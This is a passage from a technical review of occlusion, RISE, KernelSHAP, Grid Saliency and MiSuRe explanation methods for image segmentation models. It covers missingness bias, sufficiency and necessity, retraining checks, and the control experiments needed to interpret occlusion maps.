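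To apply RISE to segmentation, Hasany and colleagues replaced the class probability with the Dice score. In their examples, the RISE maps looked more like those from their own gradient method, Seg-XRes-CAM, than those from Seg-Grad-CAM. This gives their method some support, although they judged the resemblance by eye. RISE typically hides about half of the object in each run, so the Dice score depends largely on how much of the object is visible. Much of the map may therefore reproduce the segmentation mask.

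The number of masks matters because each pixel's value is an average over very different images. If the Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a pixel's average has a standard error of about 0.006 with 2,000 masks and 0.028 with 100. A piece of context that changes the average by 0.005 would have an effect smaller than the standard error in both cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks and comparing the map with occlusion and gradient maps. It also warns that random patterns may not correspond to realistic tissue.

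### KernelSHAP and its weighted fit

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple formula to many runs. Each combination is a list $z$ with a 1 for every visible region and a 0 for every hidden one. The formula assumes that contributions add up:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i z_i$$

The program chooses the values $\phi_i$ that minimise the weighted squared error

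$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left[v(z)-g(z)\right]^2, \qquad \pi(z)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. With nine regions, a combination with one visible region has 35 times the weight of a combination with four. Lundberg and Lee chose these weights because a fit over all combinations then gives exactly the Shapley values.

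For the bus, the fit has to give 0 with nothing visible and 1 with both regions visible. Each region again gets one half, so the formula predicts a score of 0.5 when only the wheels are visible. The real score is 1 if either region is enough and 0 if the model needs both. The sign of the error therefore distinguishes the two cases, although the map of fitted values is the same in both. With many regions, large errors show that the contributions are not additive, but not which regions are responsible.

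The problems with filling in hidden regions also affect KernelSHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that, by default, KernelSHAP replaces hidden inputs with reference values without taking the visible inputs into account. The weighted fit divides the scores correctly among the regions even when those scores come from unrealistic images.

### Organs and blocks in CT scans

Brioso and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to whole-body CT scans of 40 patients with blood cancers, for whom doctors were planning radiotherapy. They trained a three-dimensional nnU-Net on 32 scans to outline the lymph nodes and spleen, and explained its predictions on the other eight. An expert selects part of the predicted mask, and the program divides the surrounding area that could influence it in one of three ways:

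- **Whole organs:** each organ outlined by TotalSegmentator, an automatic segmentation program, is one region. There are about nine.
- **Regular blocks:** a regular lattice cuts the scan into blocks of roughly equal size, regardless of anatomy.
- **Pieces of organs:** the same lattice, but with each block split along organ boundaries and the background left out.

They used 1,000 combinations for whole organs and 2,000 for the other two divisions, which typically have several hundred regions. They chose these numbers by checking how much the values changed as they added combinations and how well the fit predicted held-out combinations. A scan with exactly nine organs has only 512 possible combinations, so running each one once would give exact Shapley values in about half the time.

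The test of the maps hides regions in order of importance, then in reverse order, and averages the gap between the two score curves. A large gap means that the map separates important regions from unimportant ones. The rescaled rows show the gap relative to the total fall in score when every region is hidden.

| Score | Whole organs | Pieces of organs | Regular blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.839 |
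| Dice, rescaled | 0.587 | 0.696 | 0.839 |
| True positive, rescaled | 0.678 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
| Soft Dice, rescaled | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.779 |
| False positive, rescaled | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.483 |

Regular blocks do best on every score except the last, partly because some of them contain the target. The first two rows also show how much of the prediction each division can explain. Dividing the raw gap by the rescaled one suggests that hiding all the organs lowers Dice by only about 0.26 and hiding all the pieces by about 0.29, whereas hiding all the blocks lowers it by nearly 1. Most of the evidence for the mask therefore seems to lie outside the labelled organs, in tissue that the organ-based maps never hide, probably including the lymph nodes.

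Hiding blocks produces better test results but mostly shows that the model needs to see the target. Hiding whole organs produces a map that a doctor can read, but the map accounts for only a small part of the prediction. Hiding pieces of organs is a compromise, and it did best at finding regions linked to false positives. In the scan that Brioso and colleagues show, parts of the same organ sometimes had opposite effects on the false-positive score, which a single value for the whole organ would conceal.

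They call the results preliminary because they used only eight scans and no clinicians assessed the maps. The deletion tests also use the same score and the same air-like filling as the maps, so the tests cannot show whether the rankings would hold with a different filling.

### Grid Saliency: the smallest context that is enough

Instead of giving every region a share of the credit, one can look for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. Grid Saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, does this for context. It keeps the target region $A$ visible, replaces everything else with a constant colour and searches for the context it has to restore. With $m$ for the mask of restored context and $x_m$ for the resulting image, it looks for

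$$m^* = \arg\min_m \left[\lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{u\in A}\max\bigl(f_c(u;x)-f_c(u;x_m),\,0\bigr)\right]$$

where $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. The first term penalises the amount of restored context, and the second penalises any loss of support for the class within the target region. The setting $\lambda$ decides how much evidence is worth keeping. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the penalty counts cells of the mask, restoring another cell pays off only if it raises the average output over the target by more than 0.05. The result can also be an empty mask, which means that the object needs no context.

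The search adjusts a coarse mask using the model's gradients, which the sliding filter does not need. The mask has 4 × 4 cells for the synthetic digits and 16 × 32 for street scenes. The coarse cells prevent the search from finding scattered pixels that change the output for artificial reasons.

The test with planted context had a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a background texture appeared if and only if a particular digit was present. In the weak version, the texture always accompanied that digit but also appeared with other digits. Hoyer and colleagues trained networks on all 50 combinations of ten digits and five textures in both versions.

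The first task was to detect which digit had the planted context by measuring how much importance the map gave to the surroundings. Grid Saliency gave clearly higher values for that digit than for the others, even in the weak version. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not detect it reliably. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients while the image fades in from black, gave high values for the digit with the planted context but also for digits without one. The second task, whose results appear earlier, was to find the half of the image with the planted texture.

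This test suits a method that starts with all the context hidden. The planted texture fills half of the image, so one patch of it can stand in for another, like the windows of the bus. A sliding filter would hide one patch and leave the others visible, so it might show almost no drop. Hoyer and colleagues compared Grid Saliency only with gradient methods, so nobody knows how large this disadvantage would be. The test also doesn't require a complete map, since restoring a single patch in the correct half is enough for a perfect result.

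On Cityscapes, the selected context changed with the predicted label. For poles that the network labelled correctly, 28% of the weight fell on vegetation and 23% on buildings. For poles that it mistook for buildings, 57% fell on buildings, and for those it mistook for vegetation, 63% fell on vegetation. The surroundings may have caused these mistakes, but poles mistaken for vegetation probably stand in front of trees more often than other poles do, which would raise vegetation's share even if the network weighted all context pixels equally. For whole object classes, Hoyer and colleagues therefore compared the results with a band of fixed width around each object. The network's labelling of riders still depended more on bicycles than the band alone would suggest.

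### MiSuRe: a sufficient region that can include the object

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", can also remove parts of the object. Hasany and colleagues first widen the visible area around the object, on a black background, with a 7 × 7 pixel brush. Once the region is sufficient, a second stage prunes it by minimising

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u}|m(u)| + \gamma\,R(m) + 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\text{Dice}_i$$

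where $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels in the image, $R(m)$ penalises a ragged mask, and the last term rewards agreement with the original prediction. Agreement on the object counts twice as much as agreement on the background.

The method was tested on abdominal CT slices, COCO photographs and artificial Triangle images, in which a U-Net had to segment three pieces of clothing whose centres formed a triangle and ignore the others. In each table cell, the first number is the Dice score when the model is given only the selected region, and the second is the size of that region relative to the object.

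| Method | Triangle | CT slices, U-Net | COCO, DeepLabV3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiSuRe | 0.965 / 0.63 | 0.797 / 11.4 | 0.810 / 0.22 | 3.4 s |
| RISE, values above 0.2 | 0.995 / 26.1 | 0.935 / 319 | 0.883 / 9.2 | 52 s |
| RISE, values above 0.4 | 0.984 / 5.8 | 0.656 / 121 | 0.639 / 3.0 | 52 s |
| Seg-Grad-CAM, values above 0.05 | 0.665 / 27.4 | 0.431 / 254 | 0.693 / 5.5 | 0.07 s |

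MiSuRe finds much smaller regions than the other methods. With a threshold of 0.2, RISE preserves the prediction better, but only by keeping far more of the image. On the CT slices and photographs, MiSuRe's average Dice is below 0.9, the first stage's threshold for a sufficient region, so many of the pruned regions aren't sufficient by the method's own standard.

In the photographs, the selected region was often little more than the object's outline. Hasany and colleagues suggest that the model relies on contours in photographs, whereas in CT slices it needs the whole organ and some of its surroundings. The black background may have contributed to the result in photographs. The search starts from a cut-out in the shape of the original prediction, and a thin outline preserves that shape, so the model may be recovering the mask from the cut-out instead of the evidence it normally uses.

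The size of the region also depends on the learning rate and $\lambda$. With other values, it ranged from 0.06 to 3.5 times the size of the object in the photographs. A "minimal" region is therefore the smallest that a particular search found, not a fixed property of the model.

In the photographs and CT slices, smaller objects needed larger regions relative to their size. This is partly due to geometry, because widening a disc by three pixels adds 69% to its area if its radius is 10 pixels but only 12% if its radius is 50. However, smaller objects also needed more rounds of widening, which geometry alone doesn't explain.

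### Why sufficient and necessary regions differ

Grid Saliency and MiSuRe look for regions that are enough to preserve a prediction. A sliding filter looks for regions whose loss damages it. For the bus, the two searches give opposite results:

| Model | Smallest region that preserves the label | Smallest region whose loss removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | Wheels or windows | Wheels and windows together |
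| The model needs both regions | Wheels and windows together | Wheels or windows |

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the two terms precisely. With $\varepsilon$ for a small tolerance, a set of regions $T$ is sufficient if keeping only $T$ leaves the score almost unchanged, and necessary if hiding $T$ reduces the score almost to its level with everything hidden:

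$$|v(N)-v(T)|\le\varepsilon \quad \text{(sufficient)}, \qquad |v(N\setminus T)-v(\varnothing)|\le\varepsilon \quad \text{(necessary)}$$

A sufficient set can fail to be necessary when the rest of the image also contains important evidence. To find a set that is both, the paper proposes minimising a weighted sum of the two differences. For the bus, this gives the wheels and windows together, whether either region alone is enough or the model needs both. This set is complete, but like the Shapley values, it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The paper's experiments cover tabular data and image classifiers, not segmentation.

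Two numbers for each region would distinguish a model that needs only one of the regions from a model that needs both. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses definitions from the study of causes. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the region would make the prediction appear, given an image with neither the region nor the prediction. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the region would make the prediction disappear, given an image with both the region and the prediction. Suppose the other region of the bus is visible half the time. If either region is enough, the wheels have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.5. If the model needs both regions, the values are 0.5 and 1. A program could estimate both numbers for segmentation by running the model on random combinations of visible regions, in pairs that differ in only one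 region.

There may be more than one smallest sufficient region. If either the wheels or the windows are enough, a search will return only one of them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many methods return only one sufficient set of inputs, and that the way they remove the other inputs can make a set look sufficient when the model did not use it. A search may also stop at a region that is larger than necessary. Suppose a model recognises the bus either from its destination sign alone or from the wheels and windows together. The wheels and windows are minimal in the sense that neither can be left out, but the sign is smaller. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes these two meanings of "minimal". The gradient searches of Grid Saliency and MiSuRe do not guarantee a region that is minimal in either sense.

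A region with a high Shapley value does not have to belong to a minimal sufficient set either. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes a simple text classifier for which "nice" had about three times the Shapley value of "very" but was missing from the minimal sufficient set. Both explanations were correct answers to different questions.

For a rider on a bicycle, Grid Saliency may show that the bicycle is enough context to preserve the label "rider". Testing whether the label would remain without the bicycle requires one more run, with the bicycle hidden and all other context visible. If the label remains, repeating the search with the bicycle permanently hidden can find other context that preserves it, perhaps the road or another cyclist.

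## What a change in the output does and does not show

An occlusion map rests on the inference that the model relied on a region if the output changed when the filter hid it. Reliance is only one possible explanation for the measured change, because the model may also react to the filling.

Suppose a grey square over a bicycle lowers the mean probability of "rider" from 0.90 to 0.60. If $S^*$ is the score the model would give without any information from the bicycle's pixels, the drop has two parts:

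$$D_k = \underbrace{S(x)-S^*}_{\text{loss of the bicycle}} + \underbrace{S^*-S(x_k)}_{\text{reaction to the filling}}$$

If $S^*$ is 0.85, losing the bicycle accounts for 0.05 of the drop and the grey square for the other 0.25. If $S^*$ is 0.62, almost the whole drop comes from losing the bicycle. The occlusion map is the same in both cases. Averaging over many replacements can only estimate $S^*$.

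### Other causes of a drop, and of no drop

The model may treat the filling as an object. When Ho and colleagues pasted surgical instruments over polyps, much of MedSAM's mask fell on the instrument. The filling also creates edges. A square over clear sky adds four straight lines, and a segmentation model may move a mask border to one of them. Finally, a photograph with a square hole may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on. The output may then change in ways that have little to do with what the square covers.

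A drop of zero is no easier to interpret. The two parts can cancel, for example if losing the bicycle lowers the score by 0.05 and the filling looks enough like a bicycle frame to raise it by 0.05. Other evidence, such as the windows of the bus, may be sufficient by itself. The filling may also leave the information in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring superpixels for an image classifier. Painting each superpixel in its own average colour changed the class probability less than painting them all in one colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew with the number of superpixels, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform in colour.

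The change in the mask when a grey square covers the bicycle is still a fact about the deployed model. The same square over the same bicycle will change the mask in the same way, and we can establish this without a theory of the network's internals. For some purposes this is enough. Dirt on a camera lens or a lost block in a video stream puts patches into real images, so a map of where such a patch destroys the road mask is a direct test of robustness. The out-of-distribution objection applies to the further inference that the model used the bicycle to label the rider in the original photograph.

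A model's reliance on a region also does not show that the region is good evidence for the prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* distinguishes causal validity, which means that changing a region changes the prediction, from causability, which means that the explanation helps an expert reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A model that relies on the edge of a microscope slide could produce a map with high causal validity and low causability.

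### Missingness bias in image classifiers

The clearest evidence of how strongly a model can react to the filling comes from classification. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compares a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a removed patch has to be filled with something.

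They removed 16 × 16 patches step by step from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predicted classes. For ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for ViT-S they dropped the tokens. They removed the patches in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. They estimated salience roughly, using a gradient map of a ResNet-50.

As more patches turned black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph with scattered black squares does resemble a little. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original prediction far longer, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class. Jain and colleagues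 call the convolutional network's behaviour missingness bias.

Changing the settings reduced the bias but did not remove it:

- **Filling:** the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur caused less bias, but people could still roughly recognise a completely blurred photograph, so it also hid less.
- **Size and shape:** the bias appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide and was weaker for the largest. It also appeared with superpixels.
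- **Network:** ResNet-18, VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes all showed it.

The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so a further experiment separates their effects. With black patches instead of dropped tokens, ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

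The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different filling colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly, but only because regions were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no filling colour, so this agreement is not evidence that the maps were right.

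### How far the bias carries over to segmentation

Jain and colleagues studied classifiers, and their images contained much more filling than a sliding filter produces. Their published examples remove 75 of the 196 patches (16 × 16 pixels each) in a 224 × 224 image, or 38% of the image, while a 30-pixel filter hides 0.3% of a 640 × 427 photograph. The findings apply more directly to RISE, KernelSHAP and deletion curves, which all hide many regions at once. The reaction to the filling is probably smaller for a single filter position, but so is the effect that the map is supposed to show.

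The bias should also take a different form in segmentation models than in classifiers. A segmentation model trained on 21 everyday classes has no label for crosswords, but it must still give every pixel one of its labels. Its most likely errors are local, such as when Gipiškis's FCN labelled black squares as part of an object. Leaving the hidden pixels out of the score removes many of these errors. This correction isn't possible with a classifier, because it gives the whole image a single label.

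One of their experiments comes closer to the question that context maps are meant to answer. They trained a transformer and a convolutional network to list the objects in COCO photographs, then blacked out the people in 21,634 images and checked whether the lists of other objects stayed the same. The transformer's lists changed less. This comparison cannot show whether the convolutional network reacted to the black areas or relied more than the transformer on people as evidence for other objects.

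Dropping tokens is attractive for segmentation models built on transformers, but it needs some adaptation. Their decoders usually put the tokens back into a grid before labelling the pixels, so something has to fill the gaps. The filter also becomes less precise. Jain and colleagues drop every token that the hidden region touches, so with 16-pixel tokens a 30-pixel filter removes an area 32 to 48 pixels wide, up to 2.6 times the intended area.

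### Comparing two edited images

A stronger test of dependence compares two images that both contain a filling. Shetty and colleagues, who also removed cars from street scenes, ran this test with a classifier on COCO images. For each object, they made one image without it and others that kept it but lacked one of the objects around it. A classifier that recognises keyboards should give "keyboard" a higher score when the keyboard is still there. In one photograph, the score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, and only 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed.

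The inpainter had altered both images, so the presence of an edit alone cannot explain the difference, although the two edits differed in size and position. The classifier's rate of this kind of error was 34% for the most damaging removal in each image and 24% averaged over the removals. The first figure partly reflects how many objects surround the target, because each one is another chance for an error. High accuracy did not rule out dependence on context, since the classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88 but failed the test more than 90% of the time.

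Shetty and colleagues also tested the role of context in segmentation by changing the training data, without editing the test images. They trained UperNet on three classes (car, road and sidewalk), using either all the images or only those with at least two of the classes. The table gives the IoU on images with several of the classes and on images with just one.

| Training images | Several classes | One class |
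|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.670 |
| 3,300 with at least two classes | 0.713 | 0.520 |
| The same 3,300, plus copies with objects removed | 0.86 | 0.646 |

Without training images of single classes, the IoU on such photographs fell by 0.150. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the context in its training images. But the IoU also fell by 0.084 on photographs with the usual context, probably because the model had fewer images to learn from. Only about half of the larger fall is therefore evidence of overfitting to context. The removals in the last row helped on both kinds of photograph, so they did more than weaken the dependence on context.

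Training experiments by Shetty and colleagues also show that an inpainter's flaws can affect results. On the full set of 140 classes, training on images with randomly chosen objects removed lowered the mean IoU from 0.377 to 0.320. Shetty and colleagues attribute the drop to large objects, such as beds and sofas, which are hard to remove convincingly. The drop disappeared when small objects were more likely to be chosen. A measured dependence on a large object therefore deserves more suspicion than one on a small object such as a street sign.

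### Switching off features inside the network

Another way to avoid inserted pixels is to intervene inside the network. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) treat each channel of a layer as a concept and trace how much it contributes to a prediction. They noticed that when detecting frisbees, YOLOv6, a network that draws boxes around objects, used channels that respond to dogs. After an inpainter removed the dog from one photograph, the network missed the frisbee.

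They then set the dog channels to zero. The logit for "frisbee" fell by about 6% in images with a dog but did not change significantly in images without one. The images without a dog serve as a control, because zeroing channels might disturb any prediction. The same design would work with a segmentation model, but it requires access to the model's layers.

For segmentation models, Dreyer and colleagues tested whether concepts that seemed to describe the background depended on it. They replaced the background with grey, a random colour or one of two kinds of noise, each at full and half strength, and measured how much each concept's contribution changed. This change correlated with the concept's estimated share of context (0.55 for a U-Net and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+). These are moderate correlations between two imperfect measures, but using eight backgrounds makes it less likely that one unusual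 replacement produced them.

### When a deletion curve repeats the occlusion experiment

Researchers often defend a map with a deletion curve, which has the same problem as the map. If the same filter, filling and score produce both, and the filter positions don't overlap, the first point on the curve is

$$S(x) - \max_k D_k$$

No other ranking can give the curve a lower first point, because the map ranks regions by this same measurement. If the top region ranks first because the model reacts strongly to black squares, the curve will still fall steeply and appear to confirm the map. Later points are less predetermined, since regions may interact, but they contain the same artefact. Gipiškis's curves for the airplane and the dog are open to this objection.

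Jain and colleagues tested whether deletion can distinguish a real explanation from a worthless one. They removed the top regions according to four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a second copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. On ViT-S, where regions were removed by dropping tokens, the network's own map changed the predictions most, followed by the second copy's, and the random map had little effect. This pattern fits Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion scores for classifiers, in which maps made with grey squares barely beat random ones on ImageNet.

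Deleting pixels in random order is a tricky baseline. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes it in a comparison of six attribution methods and concludes that deleting pixels lowers the score both by removing the information they carried and by isolating the pixels that remain. Deleting scattered pixels breaks up more of the image than deleting the same number in one block. A fair random control should therefore leave gaps of the same size and shape as those left by the map being tested.

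The choice of filling also affects which explanation method ranks highest. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that fillings range from a simple average colour to inpainting and that benchmarks based on deletion contradict one another. Some benchmarks remove the most influential regions first and others the least influential, which adds to the disagreement. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports conflicting rankings, and that some evaluations require too much computation to be practical. Blücher and colleagues propose a measure that separates the ranking from the filling, and report consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding regions.

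Pihlgren and Främling subtracted the score for one order from the score for the other, which removes any damage from the filling that is the same in both orders. Suppose the average score is 0.40 when the most important regions are covered first and 0.70 when the least important are covered first. If a harsher filling lowers both averages by 0.15, to 0.25 and 0.55, the difference stays at 0.30. Someone who looked only at the score for covering the most important regions first would think the map had improved. The subtraction does not remove damage that depends on what the filling covers, such as the damage from a black square that stands out on sky but not on asphalt.

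### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2018, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It trains new copies of the model on images with blacked-out pixels, so that such images are no longer out-of-distribution. If a new copy's accuracy falls when some pixels are removed, the unfamiliar look of the gaps is a less likely cause.

Jain and colleagues adapted the idea by removing a random half of the patches during training. After this training, ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less readily, and the deletion test could distinguish its own map from the other three. Retraining hardly changed ViT-S, so they consider it unnecessary for that network. These results are good evidence that unfamiliarity with black patches, rather than the loss of information, caused much of the earlier damage.

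The drawback is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the original identifies a bus by its wheels and ignores the windows. A copy trained on buses with hidden wheels will learn to use the windows, so hiding the wheels won't reduce its accuracy. Wheels would then appear unimportant because the images contain enough other information to identify a bus, even though the original model relies on the wheels. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors for one ResNet-50.

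If the program removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, and these cover the object, a retrained segmentation model can learn to predict the mask from the hole. Random gaps avoid this because their position doesn't depend on the object. For a sliding filter, one could briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on images with a grey square in a random place, then make an occlusion map with both the original and the copy. A bright spot that appears in both maps is probably not a reaction to an unfamiliar square. If the spot is missing from the copy's map, the result is ambiguous, because the copy may have become used to the square or may have learned to use other evidence.

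### Randomised weights and planted evidence

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check that compares the map for the trained model with one for the same network with random weights. If the map explains what the model has learned, the two should differ.

An explanation map should change when the model's trained weights are replaced with random ones. A gradient method can fail this test by tracing the edges in the image. Occlusion can fail it because a network with random weights still responds to its input, and a black square changes the input more over a white airplane than over a dark hangar. The map may then show little more than the difference between the filling and the original pixels. For segmentation, both maps should use the target region from the trained model, because the random network's own mask has no meaning. If the two maps look alike, the trained model's map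 probably shows contrast rather than learned evidence. If they differ, the map has met a minimum requirement, but its bright spots could still be reactions to the filling, since training also shapes how a network reacts to black squares.

A stricter test is to plant the evidence that a model must use. Zhou and colleagues altered datasets so that a model could perform well only by relying on known features, which a correct explanation should then identify. Grid Saliency applied a similar idea to segmentation, using textured backgrounds. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of artificial birds from which a program can remove a single part, such as the beak. Because the birds are synthetic, the version without the beak is still a complete image, so comparing the model's outputs for the two versions measures the beak's importance without a grey square or an inpainter.

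Such tests also help in choosing settings. One could train a segmentation model on images in which a small coloured marker decides whether the object belongs to class A or class B, confirm that swapping the marker swaps the labels, and then see which filters and fillings reveal the marker. A setting that misses it is a poor choice for finding small pieces of context. However, a setting that reveals one conspicuous marker may still miss a shadow or a texture spread over half the photograph.

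### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular explanation methods can be no better than guessing when a user who sees only the explanation has to choose between two possible behaviours of the model. The behaviours concern what happens when one input changes by up to a small amount $\delta$, such as whether the output rises, falls or stays the same.

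The theorem has four conditions. The first two concern the method:

- **Completeness:** the values for all inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then the value of an input depends only on its own function.
- **A distant baseline:** the baseline includes values of the input more than $\delta$ away from its actual value.
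- **A flexible model:** the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks with ReLU units can represent such functions.

Under these conditions, every rule for reading the explanation satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In a test of whether the model responds to an input, sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting no response when there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always reporting a response gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both measures refer to the worst case over all possible models, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that every explanation of every trained network is useless.

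SHAP, which assigns Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two conditions, completeness and linearity. Single-region occlusion is linear only if the filter positions don't overlap. In that case, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each position, the drop at a position depends only on that position's function. But occlusion is not complete when regions interact, because the drops may not add up to the whole effect. For the bus, the drops for the wheels and windows add up to 0 if either is enough and to 2 if both are required, although the whole effect is 1 in each case. If the positions overlap, linearity fails too, because averaging gives a pixel part of its neighbours' effect. A Dice score falls outside the theorem for another reason. It changes in jumps, so it cannot represent the piecewise linear functions in the last condition.

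The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to the ordinary occlusion map, but a similar counterexample is easy to construct. In one example, the score depends on the brightness of one patch, which is 180 in the photograph and is replaced with black when the patch is occluded.

| Brightness of the patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black filling) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 175 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
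| 180 (original) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 185 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Occluding the patch lowers the score by 0.30 in both models, but slightly brightening it raises one model's score and lowers the other's. The drop measures exactly how much the score changes when the patch turns black. Because it compares only the scores for the original and black patches, it doesn't show how the model responds to values in between.

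Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it directly, which can work better than a complex attribution method. In their experiments, they established the right answers by changing an input in 20 steps, over a range of 10% on either side. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on tabular data, but on images all five performed about as well as guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, a much smaller area than a filter covers, and did not include segmentation.

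*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models may use different inputs. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a second segmentation model, trained in the same way from a different random start, may produce a different occlusion map without either map being wrong.

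### Controls for a bright spot

The most useful control is to put the same filling where it should not matter. In the invented example of the rider, the researcher covers the bicycle with a 50-pixel square, then does the same to 20 other places, such as wall, road and parked cars. These places should be about as far from the rider as the bicycle is, and the square should stand out against them about as much as it does against the bicycle. The researcher has to choose them before looking at the map, because picking places that the map shows as dark would guarantee success.

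The next table gives invented drops in the mean probability of "rider", computed over the visible pixels of the rider.

| Filling | Bicycle | Other places, average | Other places, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Blur | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Patches from other images, ten draws | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Inpainted street | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

A grey square causes a drop of about 0.015 anywhere in the neighbourhood, so 0.045 is a better estimate of the bicycle's effect than the full drop of 0.060. Covering the bicycle also causes the largest drop of the 21 places. If the bicycle were no different from the other places, this would happen by chance about once in 21 times. One photograph is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the comparison needs repeating on others.

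Using several fillings helps because crude and realistic ones tend to err in opposite directions. In the table, covering the bicycle causes a larger drop than covering any other place with all four fillings, which no single artefact easily explains. If only the grey square produced a large drop, its colour or edges would be the likelier cause. In the flood-mapping study, changing the filling alone reversed which areas looked important.

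Random fillings need repeated draws, and the spread between draws should be reported. If the drops for the ten patches over the bicycle have a standard deviation of 0.03, their average of 0.071 has a standard error of about 0.009, so it is clearly distinguishable from zero, whereas an average drop of 0.01 would not be. The values also need to stay unscaled so that they can be compared with those from other places.

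These controls take little computation. Each of the 21 places needs 13 runs, one for each of the three fillings and ten for the patches. At 50 milliseconds per run, the 273 runs take 14 seconds, not counting the inpainter's time. Repeating everything with filters of 25 and 100 pixels brings the total to 819 runs and 41 seconds. That is feasible for a few bright spots but not for every position on a dense map, so it makes sense to find candidates with the map and then test them with the controls.

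*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* overlaps with this list but gives more weight to realism. It recommends blurring, inpainting with neighbouring tissue or slightly changing the colours to imitate differences in staining, and advises against zeros and solid colours. *IBO* (2024) takes the same approach to evaluation, filling hidden tissue with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This is reasonable advice where a flat square looks nothing like tissue. But the recommended fillings are all mild, and a small colour change leaves every cell in place, so a lack of response to them is poor evidence that a region is irrelevant. A solid colour is still useful as one of several fillings if the same square also covers control areas.

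The recommendations also include using deletion and insertion curves or ROAR to verify that removing highly ranked regions does more damage than removing low-ranked ones. This resembles the comparison with other places, except that the map determines which places are compared. A deletion curve would be a more independent check if it used a different filling from the map's.

Their remaining advice is to report at least one gradient method and one perturbation method together and to describe where they disagree. If both highlight the same region, the evidence is stronger, because the gradient map doesn't depend on how hidden pixels are filled. However, as Dreyer and colleagues observe, attribution maps for segmentation models typically resemble the predicted mask, so two methods will often agree on the object whatever the model relied on. Agreement outside the mask, such as on a bicycle when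 the rider is the segmented object, is much less likely to be accidental.
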